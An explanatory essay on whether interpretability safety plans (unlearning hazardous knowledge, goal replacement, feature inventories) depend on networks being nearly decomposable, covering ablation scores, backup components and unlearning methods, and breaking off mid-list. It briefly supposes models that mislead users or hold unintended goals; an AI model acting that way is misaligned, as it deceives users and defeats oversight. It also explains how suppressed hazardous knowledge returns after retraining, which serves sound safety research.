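# How interpretability-based safety plans depend on networks being nearly decomposable

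## Near-decomposability and the three safety plans that assume it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a trained neural network's internal parts to explain how it produces its outputs. Developers design the training process rather than the inner workings it produces, and even they usually do not understand those workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and editing their internal mechanisms among the field's aims. Three plans for making AI systems safe depend heavily on this kind of work.

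One plan, which researchers call unlearning, is to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. A language model trained on the scientific literature may hold information that would help somebody build a biological weapon, and developers would like to delete it while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge of biology intact.

Another plan is to replace an advanced system's goal when it is not the one its designers intended. If an identifiable part of the network holds the goal, engineers could find that part and put a better goal in its place, while the system kept its knowledge and skills.

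The most ambitious plan is to make a complete inventory of the properties the network represents. Researchers would check each property and, if all were harmless, conclude that the network contains nothing dangerous.

The three safety plans need a trained network to be nearly decomposable, at least around the dangerous part. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, used the term for systems with strong interactions within each part and only weak ones between parts. A car is an example, since a mechanic can swap the alternator without disturbing the brakes. In an integrated system, the parts depend on one another so strongly that nobody could state or change the function of one part alone.

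### What a network is made of

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. The activations are the numbers that the network computes from each input. A neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer feeds later ones. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

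A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a text being in Hebrew or a picture containing a curve. Researchers usually take a feature to correspond to a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed ratio of activity across many neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to Hebrew text twice as strongly as a second neuron does, and both also respond to other things. Neither neuron alone represents Hebrew, but the two-to-one pattern of activity across them might. The amount of activation along that pattern would then measure how strongly the feature is present. Researchers often use "feature" for the pattern as well as the property. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend distinguishing the two, because what a network represents is a separate question from what inside it does the representing.

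A component is any candidate part of a network: a set of weights, a neuron, an attention head, or a direction. Ablating a component means switching it off, for example by setting it to zero, and rerunning the network to see what changes. If ablating one direction ruins a model's Hebrew but leaves its French intact, researchers have some reason to think the model relies on that direction for Hebrew.

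### Simon's two conditions

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) defines near-decomposability by two properties. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the others affect it through their overall state but not their internal details.

His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures throughout the building.

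The mathematical description is a table with one number for each pair of cubicles, giving how fast heat flows between them. When the table lists each room's cubicles together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below a small threshold, which Simon called ε. With a lower threshold, fewer systems count as nearly decomposable. The threshold also determines what counts as a subsystem. In chemistry, an ε just below the strength of a covalent bond makes molecules the subsystems, linked by the weaker forces between them.

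Decomposability is therefore a matter of degree. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, describes a range from aggregative systems through nearly decomposable ones to integrated ones. Simon and later philosophers, including Bechtel and Richardson (1993) in *Discovering Complexity*, worked out this range. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, point out that the concentration of a fluid is a sum over particles. It is aggregative, because rearranging the particles does not change it. Simon's building is nearly decomposable, and so is a firm whose employees deal mostly with colleagues in their own department. A regular network of simple nodes is an example of an integrated system. Povich and Craver observe that no intermediate group of nodes in such a network forms a unit, so there is nothing between the single nodes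 and the behaviour of the whole.

Bechtel and Richardson regarded taking a system apart and assigning its functions to particular parts as useful but fallible heuristics. Both heuristics assume that nature is separable to a significant degree, which is sometimes false. The last part of their book *Discovering Complexity*, "Emergent Mechanism", includes a chapter on interconnected networks.

### Four rooms exchanging heat

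A smaller, invented building makes the difference between the nearly decomposable and the integrated case easy to calculate. It has four rooms in two pairs, A₁ with A₂ and B₁ with B₂. (Each pair plays the role of one of Simon's rooms, and each room the role of a cubicle.) At every step a room's new temperature is a weighted average: 0.68 of its own temperature, 0.30 of its partner's, and 0.01 of each of the other two. For A₁ that gives

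$$A_1' = 0.68A_1 + 0.30A_2 + 0.01B_1 + 0.01B_2$$

Subtracting the matching equation for A₂ cancels the B terms, so the difference between the partners is multiplied by 0.68 − 0.30 = 0.38 at each step. The pair's new average is 0.98 times its old average plus 0.02 times the other pair's, so the difference between the pairs shrinks more slowly, multiplied by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 at each step.

In the second building, the weights are 0.50 for the room itself, 0.20 for its partner and 0.15 for each of the other two rooms. The same subtraction gives factors of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 within a pair and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 between pairs. If every difference starts at 10 degrees, the differences in the two buildings change as follows.

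| Step | First building, within a pair | First building, between pairs | Second building, within a pair | Second building, between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 8.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

After five steps in the first building, partners' temperatures are within a tenth of a degree of each other, while the pairs are still more than 8 degrees apart. The gap between the pairs takes 17 steps to halve, so for a long stretch two temperatures describe the building almost as well as four. The second building has no such stage, because by the time partners reach nearly the same temperature, the pairs have almost done so too. Treating a pair as a unit therefore saves nothing, even though partners still exchange more heat with each other than with any of the others (0.20 against 0.15).

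In the example, A₁ takes the same share from B₁ as from B₂, so only the average of the B rooms can affect it in either building. Simon's second condition does not need this symmetry, because the dependence on the aggregate comes from fast equalization within the pair. If A₁ in the first building took 0.02 from B₁ and nothing from B₂, the difference between the B rooms would affect A₁ for only a few steps, because B₁ and B₂ would soon have nearly the same temperature.

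### What carries over to a trained network

Simon's criterion concerns change over time, and a trained network has no obvious counterpart to rooms settling toward a common temperature. Its weights are fixed, and each input passes through the layers in sequence to produce an output. To apply to a network, the criterion has to be restated in terms of how much intervening on one component changes the others.

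We can run this test on the rooms too. If we warm both B rooms by 10 degrees, then one step later A₁ is 0.2 degrees warmer than it would otherwise have been in the first building, and 3 degrees warmer in the second. On this reading, a network is nearly decomposable to the extent that interventions on its components resemble the first case. The condition about aggregates has a rough equivalent, which is that the rest of the network should respond only to some summary of what a component computes, such as the strength of activation along one direction, and not to how the component arrived at it.

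Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, distinguishes near-decomposability of structure from near-decomposability of behaviour, and notes that the interaction tables of real systems often lack the clear blocks in Simon's. In a neural network, the weights are the structure and the effects of interventions are the behaviour. The safety plans need near-decomposability of behaviour, because an engineer who deletes a component wants to know what else will break, and a pattern in the weights is at best indirect evidence of that.

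The building is easy to analyse partly because its shares of heat are constant. In a network, the strength of an interaction depends on the input. A neuron that outputs zero on one text passes nothing on, but it may matter a great deal on another text. Two components that look independent on one collection of texts may therefore interact on another. Weak links can also add up. In the first building, the extra heat in the B rooms eventually spreads evenly and leaves every room 5 degrees warmer. A language model sends its activations through many layers and repeats the process for each new piece of text it writes, so a small side effect has many chances to grow, and a test that measures effects only one layer ahead could miss it.

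Simon's reason for expecting near-decomposability in nature is also hard to apply to neural networks. He imagined two watchmakers who are often interrupted. Tempus assembles each watch in one go and loses all his work when interrupted, while Hora builds stable subassemblies and loses only the unfinished one. Simon argued that complex systems built from stable parts likewise have time to evolve, so we should expect the ones we find in nature to be built that way. A neural network, by contrast, is complete before training starts, though useless, and training adjusts its weights together in small steps rather than assembling parts. Training could still favour separable parts for other reasons, but the watchmaker argument gives little reason to assume that trained networks are nearly decomposable.

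### The answer depends on the component

The second building divides perfectly into four quantities, although it looked integrated and would not divide into pairs of rooms. The quantities are the average temperature of all the rooms, the gap between the pairs, the gap inside A and the gap inside B. The average never changes, the gap between the pairs shrinks by a factor of 0.4 each step, and the other two gaps each shrink by a factor of 0.3. None of the four affects the others. However, changing one quantity alone requires changing several rooms together. For instance, warming A₁ by a degree and cooling A₂ by a degree changes only the gap inside A.

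Directions in a network's activations are components of this sort, each spread over many neurons in fixed proportions. The trick works for the building because the arithmetic is linear. Networks are not linear, so nobody can guarantee that they have cleanly separable components, and researchers have to search for them.

Neurons and attention heads, the obvious candidates for a network's nearly separable parts, have done badly. Sharkey and colleagues report that both tend to respond to several different kinds of thing, and that some representations may span more than one layer. Directions in activation space look more promising. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes a 2023 study in which Anthropic researchers redescribed the activity of a 512-neuron layer as more than 4,000 features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations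 as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But features that are easy to interpret may not be separable under intervention, and their number is partly the experimenters' choice, because a larger dictionary divides the same activity more finely.

Williams and colleagues argue that this is not a problem, because no single decomposition is the true one and a decomposition is good if it helps with the purpose at hand, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. That seems right as an account of explanation, but it leaves the safety plans less choice of decomposition than it might appear to, because each plan already has a fixed purpose. Someone who wants to delete a piece of knowledge needs components that can be deleted without wider damage, and a decomposition that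 makes the network easier to read may not provide them.

Kästner and Crook (2024) say in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that how often suitable components exist is an empirical question, and they are fairly optimistic. Their main case is a circuit (a connected group of neurons) that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. It involves about 50,000 weights and other parameters across five early layers. Chris Olah and his colleagues traced it and understood it well enough to set the weights of an artificial version by hand and get closely similar responses. Rabiza is more doubtful. The full classifier has 22 layers and at least 5 million parameters, and the 512-neuron layer came from a model with only one layer. He thinks large networks often resemble systems that do not decompose.

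The curve circuit shows that one function in one network can be isolated and rebuilt. It is less clear how far this result generalizes. Simon raised one reason for doubt about his own thesis, which is that complex systems without separable parts may largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, the circuits researchers have explained are disproportionately the separable ones, which makes them a poor sample of the whole network.

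## Four things a plan may require of a network's parts

The three safety plans depend on near-decomposability in different ways. Four requirements cover most of what they need:

- Localization: a small set of components that researchers can identify carries the function.
- Selectivity: changing those components alters that function and little else.
- Coverage: the components that researchers have identified account for everything in the network that matters to safety.
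- Durability: the result holds on new inputs and after further training.

Like Simon's ε, "small" and "little" have no fixed threshold, so whoever carries out a plan has to decide how much damage is acceptable. A network can meet one requirement and fail another, so each needs its own test.

### Testing localization and selectivity

To test localization, researchers ablate the components and measure how far performance on the task falls. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express the result as a necessity score. If M is the network's performance on a task and M₋ₛ its performance with the set of components S switched off, then

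$$\text{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M}$$

They recommend ablating random sets of the same size for comparison, because removing any large piece of a network does some harm. For selectivity they use a specificity score:

$$\text{Specificity}(S,B) = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

Here s(S, B) is the drop in performance on the target task B when S is off. The sum runs over B and a list of control tasks.

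Suppose two networks each score 90 out of 100 on a test of hazardous knowledge and 90 on a test of harmless knowledge. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25. Each network has a component C, which we switch off.

| | Hazardous test | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|
| Either network, intact | 90 | 90 |
| First network, C off | 30 | 89 |
| Second network, C off | 50 | 55 |

The first network loses 60 points on the hazardous test and 1 on the harmless one, which gives a specificity of 60/61, or 0.98. The second loses 40 and 35, for a specificity of 40/75, or 0.53, where 0.5 would mean equal harm to both. The necessity scores are 0.67 and 0.44. (A network reduced to guessing would get 0.72.)

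Deleting C works well in the first network. In the second, it destroys a lot of useful knowledge and still leaves the score on hazardous questions far above chance.

C may still help with detection in the second network, because a detector only reads C's activation and doesn't affect the network's abilities. Say C's activation is around 8 on hazardous questions and around 3 on harmless ones. An alarm set at 5 would tell them apart, even though setting C to zero would damage both tasks. The ablation table shows that the network uses C for both tasks, but not whether C's activation differs between them. If it were around 8 on both, the alarm would go off for harmless questions too.

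An engineer could also cap C at 3. If that damaged only the hazardous task, C's activity above 3 would be a selective component, and C as a whole would be too coarse a unit.

The specificity score means little without the necessity score, since losses of 6 and 0.1 points give the same 0.98 as losses of 60 and 1. Specificity also depends on the list of controls. If the first network lost 1 point on each of twenty harmless tests, its specificity would fall to 60/80, or 0.75, though the damage to any one ability would be as small as before. Damage to an ability left off the list would not affect the score at all.

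### Shared components in real models

Something like the second network occurs in practice. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks (whole layers of neurons). For each task, they found the 10% of components that scored highest for importance on each of 1,000 examples, then kept those that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

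For most tasks, ablating this set hurt performance more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, so the method did localize components that mattered. But the components were not selective for the task, since ablating the set for a different task hurt almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of scoring importance and 5.4 with another. The sets for different tasks largely consisted of the same MLP blocks.

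Single neurons were much more selective, in that ablating a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did. However, the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of those that scored highly on a typical example. If the other 96% also contribute to the task, an engineer who dealt only with the recurring neurons would miss most of the mechanism. Some of those others are probably noise, since the two scoring methods often disagreed about which neurons mattered.

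### Components that back each other up

Now take a third invented network, in which either of two components, D and E, can do the hazardous task alone.

| | Hazardous test | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 |
| D off | 90 | 90 |
| E off | 90 | 90 |
| D and E off | 30 | 89 |

As a pair, D and E meet both localization and selectivity. But a researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with the task. The interaction between them is the joint loss minus the two separate losses:

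$$60 - 0 - 0 = 60$$

If their effects simply added up, it would be zero.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar case in mice. Both hemispheres of the brain show preparatory activity before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement.

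Language models also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds imperfect compensation across model sizes and families. The best-documented example is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help produce the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The gap was 2.57, and ablating the three heads reduced it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

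Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant component in every measurement made of it in the intact network. To tell the two apart, they ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and measure how much its effect grows. This method scored 0.94 at picking out the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best standard method that uses only the intact network scored 0.67.

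The method needs the main heads as a starting point. The third invented network has no such starting point, because D and E look equally irrelevant. Researchers would have to ablate pairs, and even the smallest collection in Li and Subramani's study has 229,376 neurons, which form about 26 billion pairs.

Backups may not be dormant, however. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, looked at how four models judge whether a statement is true. One or two neurons carried just over half of the effect in each model. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they turned it down in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through nothing (λ = 0) to its reverse (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line:

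$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope γ. These components already worked against the main signal in the intact network, and their opposition weakened as the signal did. A deletion therefore appears to activate a backup when it only reduces existing opposition. If most backups work this way, they should be easier to find, because they have a measurable effect before anyone removes anything. The 0.67 in Gong and colleagues' experiment suggests that the usual tools mostly miss this effect.

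Researchers can also do the reverse, switching off nearly everything and then restoring a few components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the sufficiency score as the share of performance that survives. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of test on six neurons involved in a narrow behaviour concerning "an" and vowels. The experimenters tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons and measured how far the model's predictions were from those of the intact model. The distance was 4.56 with none of the six restored, 0.06 with all of them, and 0.68 with one particular neuron. Adding a second neuron reduced it to 0.07, so the other four were almost redundant.

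The drawback is that the restored components then work in an unusual setting. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that replacing the signals outside a circuit can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 persistent cases they selected.

### Testing coverage and durability

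To test coverage, researchers have to look for what they left out. For a single behaviour, they can remove the components they have identified and search the rest of the network for a backup, meaning another way of producing the behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a search for backups to the circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In all four models, the search found almost nothing once the original circuit was removed. So not every behaviour has a backup, although the paper notes that a different dataset or a much larger set of connections might still reveal one.

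Such a clean result seems to be unusual. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Part of the reason may lie in the methods. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, warns that methods which favour a few clear components risk overlooking parts of a mechanism that are widely distributed or inactive. Pushing for localization can therefore cost coverage. (The reverse is also possible. A list of every weight in a network leaves nothing out, but it doesn't locate anything.)

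Coverage in the safety sense is even harder, because it includes dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The first invented network passes the tests for localization and selectivity with C, but it might still hold other hazardous knowledge in a component that no one has examined.

Durability needs two tests. The first is to repeat the measurements on new inputs, such as reworded questions or questions in another language. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat-formatted text, but that failed to generalize to ordinary web text. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits also depend strongly on the chosen dataset and often fail to transfer to unfamiliar inputs.

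The other test is to train the altered network further and see whether the function returns. If a short round of training raised the first network's hazardous score from 30 back to 85, C would have met localization and selectivity but not durability. Hu and colleagues mention a parallel in zebra finches, which recover their song after permanent damage to a brain region involved in singing.

### What each plan needs

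The plans combine the requirements differently.

| Plan | Localization | Selectivity | Coverage | Durability | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hazardous knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Replace the goal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A single point of control |
| List and check every feature | No | No | Yes | No | Weak interaction between features |

Removal needs localization so that engineers know what to delete, selectivity so that the model stays useful, and durability so that nobody can easily restore the knowledge. It doesn't need coverage of the whole network, though localization does require engineers to find every component that carries the hazardous knowledge, including backups like D and E.

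Goal replacement needs all of this, and the goal must also direct behaviour from a single place. A goal could be well localized in three components that each guide the system in a different kind of situation, but replacing the content of only one would give the system conflicting goals. One possible test is to copy a component's activations from a run in which the system pursues one goal into a run in which it pursues another. If that component is the single point of control, behaviour should switch to the copied goal in every kind of situation.

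A plan to list every feature needs coverage, so it is closely tied to the strong feature hypothesis, roughly the claim that interpretable features account for everything a network computes. It also needs weak interaction, because checking features one at a time could miss a danger that arises only when several harmless ones combine. Selectivity matters less because the aim is to inspect features, not change them. Durability also matters less because developers who train the network further can make a new list, although that could be expensive.

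### Finding a danger and ruling one out

An exhaustive guarantee that a network contains nothing worrying needs coverage, but an existence proof that it contains something worrying does not.

Suppose researchers find a component that becomes active when a model misleads its user, and ablating it makes the model more honest. They have learned something important even if they understand only 1% of the network, and nothing in the other 99% can overturn that finding. If they find no such component, the mechanism could still be in the 99% they haven't explored.

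A failed search is still evidence. Say researchers think there is a 10% chance that a network contains a certain dangerous mechanism, and their search would find it 70% of the time if it were there, with no false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90} \approx 0.03$$

That is a real improvement on 10%, but it isn't a guarantee. The 70% is also hard to justify. Researchers can plant known mechanisms in a network and count how many they find, but mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be harder to spot.

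### Localize, intervene, certify

One proposal from 2026 is that interpretability should aim for something between these two by making models debuggable the way software is. Engineers can't prove that a large program will never fail, but they can prove that one routine behaves correctly on a specified range of inputs. The proposal has three stages.

Researchers begin by localizing a failure, which means finding the mechanism responsible. In its strongest form, this includes searching a bounded set of inputs for counterexamples, where the failure occurs while the mechanism is inactive or the mechanism is active without the failure. The main requirement here is localization, but the search also partly tests coverage, because it would expose a second route to the same failure, such as E when D is off.

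Next they intervene on the mechanism. The change must be selective, removing the failure without causing damage elsewhere in the chosen set of inputs. Its effect must also be predictable, and Lee and colleagues, who make a similar case for debugging, see this as the hardest requirement to meet. They point out that changing a feature often affects several behaviours, that the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and that several features may seem to explain one behaviour equally well.

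Certification means proving that the result holds for every input in the set. It adds coverage of the chosen domain and durability under new inputs, but not durability under further training, which changes the weights that the proof was about.

Certification is easy for some domains. A computer can try all 810,000 ways to ask for the sum of two three-digit numbers in a fixed wording. But a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 pieces, so any guarantee over a domain that large has to come from mathematical proof.

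Work on such proofs has started. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in vision models and prove that they agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Circuits* instead guarantees that the process of finding a circuit is stable when the dataset changes. Neither proves that a language model is free of some harmful behaviour. Such a proof would also require a precise boundary for the domain, and "questions that would help someone build a biological weapon" doesn't have one. A user who disguises such a question may put it outside the set of inputs the engineers certified.

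## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained network

The surest way to remove knowledge from a model is to filter it out of the training data and retrain the model from scratch. That is too expensive to repeat every time a problem turns up, so researchers try to change the trained model's weights instead. They use a forget set of text containing the knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set of text on which it should perform as well as before.

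The argument for finding the knowledge and then deleting it has four premises:

1. The hazardous knowledge sits in some of the network's components and not in the others.
2. Researchers can find those components.
3. Changing those components removes the knowledge.
4. The rest of the model's knowledge survives.

Premises 1 and 2 together amount to localization, premise 3 needs durability, and premise 4 is selectivity. Premise 3 has caused researchers the most trouble, though it may look too obvious to need testing, since one would expect to remove knowledge from the place where it sits. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists erasing concepts and editing localized knowledge among the safety applications of interpretability.

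### Locating a fact and editing it

Kevin Meng and his colleagues published ROME, an influential locate-then-edit method, in 2022. It relies on a procedure called causal tracing, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Researchers run the model three times:

- On the intact prompt, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save all its activations.
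- They add random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
- They repeat the noisy run, but paste in the saved activations at one word and one layer (or a few neighbouring layers).

If the probability recovers in the last run, the pasted activations must carry information about the fact. The size of the recovery is the tracing effect:

$$\text{Effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt, restored activations}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt})$$

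On average, the effects were largest in the early and middle MLP blocks, so ROME edits one of those. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layer 6 by default.

The edit treats part of the MLP block as a memory. Mention of the Space Needle produces a pattern of neuron activity, the key k\*, and a weight matrix W converts it into an output Wk\*. ROME searches for an output v\* that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris", and then changes the matrix:

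$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk^*)\,u^\top, \qquad u \cdot k^* = 1$$

Multiplying this out gives W′k\* = v\*, so the Space Needle's key now produces the new output. For any other key k, the output moves by u·k times the full change. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose the u that minimizes these side effects on average.

Suppose keys had only two numbers each. The fact to change has the key (1, 0), and a fact to keep has the key (0.6, 0.8). With u = (1, 0), the second fact would receive 0.6 of the change, but with u = (1, −0.75) it would receive 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Another fact to keep, with the key (0, 1), would then receive −0.75 of the change, and no u that still changes the first fact protects both of the others. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so u can protect more facts, but there are also far more facts to protect.

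ROME overwrites an old fact with a new one. An engineer who only wants to delete a fact can instead minimize the probability that the network gives the correct answer.

### Training the knowledge away

Gradient-based methods don't need to locate anything first. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, treat one called SimNPO as the state of the art. For each question x in the forget set, it takes the answer y that the model should lose and computes the probability π(y|x) that the model gives it. Training then adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

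$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) - \delta\right)$$

Here |y| is the length of the answer, β and δ are settings, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is high when the model is confident in the answer. To protect everything else, training also lowers the ordinary loss on the retain set, so the full objective is

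$$\gamma\,\ell_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

where γ and α set the balance between forgetting and retaining.

The strength of the push depends on how well the model still remembers. Let p be the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives each word piece of the answer. Differentiating the forget loss shows that each example pushes on the weights in proportion to

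$$w = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + e^{-\delta}}$$

With Boglioni and colleagues' settings of β = 10 and δ = 1.5, w is 1.22 when p is 0.9 but only 0.009 when p is 0.5. Training therefore has little further effect on an answer once the model becomes unsure of it. This limits the damage to other abilities, though it may leave traces of the knowledge.

The objective doesn't specify where in the network to change the weights. Two changes score equally well if they make the answer equally improbable and reduce performance on the retain set by the same amount. Localized unlearning combines the two approaches by selecting some of the weights, freezing the rest and applying a gradient-based method to the selected weights.

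### Does finding knowledge help to remove it?

If premise 3 is true, an edit should work best where tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and tried a ROME edit at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

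At layer 6, edits worked very slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, edit success and tracing effect were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Those numbers make the contrast look a little larger than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

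The proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information builds up as it passes through the layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. If so, tracing shows where information travels but doesn't establish where to intervene. The study is three years old and covers short English statements in models that are small by current standards, so it is weak evidence about how a frontier model stores knowledge of biology.

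A defender of localization could also reply that causal tracing is a poor way to find knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) addressed this objection in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They worked with value vectors, each of which is what one neuron in an MLP block adds to the block's output when active.

Researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about fictitious authors but held back a tenth of the data. They then picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the held-back tenth, so anything the models learned from it had to be stored in those vectors. Finally, they made the models unlearn that tenth in two ways, allowing changes either only to the vectors that held the knowledge or only to a different random 10%.

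The right location gave no reliable advantage over the wrong one. The smallest p-value was 0.31 across 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning objectives, two models and two ways of measuring the balance between forgetting and retaining. In one typical case, the model scored 0.619 with the right location and 0.625 with the wrong one, where higher is better.

This may have been because the objectives depended mainly on the model's final outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective, which pushed the output of every MLP block toward that of a model never trained on the held-back data. The wrong value vectors could meet this objective about as well as the right ones.

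Lee and colleagues used three existing methods for finding where knowledge is stored to choose 10% of the value vectors in ordinary trained models. All three gave a worse balance than a random 10%, though sometimes only slightly.

### Suppression and erasure

Changing the wrong weights can still suppress a hazardous answer. Suppose a component C adds 5 to a model's score for that answer, and the model gives the answer whenever the total is above 2. An engineer could reduce C's contribution to zero, or train another component, D, to subtract 5 on the same questions. Either change brings the total to 0, so the two edited models would give identical answers to those questions.

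Erasure reduces C's contribution to zero, while suppression cancels it with D. The difference matters when someone trains the model further. If that training halves D's effect, the total in the suppressed model rises to 2.5 and the hazardous answer comes back. This can't happen in the erased model, because C no longer contributes anything.

Tests of a model's answers therefore can't establish that knowledge is gone. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) describes a test of the weights instead. It uses hundreds of "concept vectors", each a set of weights that encodes a concrete concept in one of two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

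That result favours localization, but it is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding, because they measured how much the model forgot and retained, not how well the forgetting lasted. Suppression can do just as well on their measure. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the MLP layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer. One way to find the lookup layers is with probes, simple classifiers that read a property (here, which sport an athlete plays) from each layer's activations. The paper's hypothesis is that forgetting is more likely to last if engineers edit the lookup layers, because an adversary may find another way to extract a fact that remains in the activations.

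### A test with known locations

To test whether accurate targeting makes removal last, researchers need a model in which they already know where the knowledge is. If they used a localization method to find it, they would only be measuring whether two methods agree. Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, published in July 2026, to avoid this problem. Like Lee and colleagues, they chose the location before the model learned the data.

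The researchers continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and material about 1,200 invented people, including their e-mail addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the knowledge to be removed was in a known 15% of the eligible weights.

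This restriction did little harm to the models' general abilities, but it made memorization harder. When the researchers assigned each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model learned the personal details well enough to be useful for the test.

The localization score is the probability that an unlearning method changed a randomly chosen weight inside the correct 15% more than a randomly chosen weight outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues used several definitions of "changed more", including how far the change reversed the original learning, and reported each method's score under the definition that favored it most.

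They compared three existing methods:

- AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME that restricts its edits so as to leave other facts alone.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the network where the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to retain diverge, and changes only those.
- SimNPO can change any weight.

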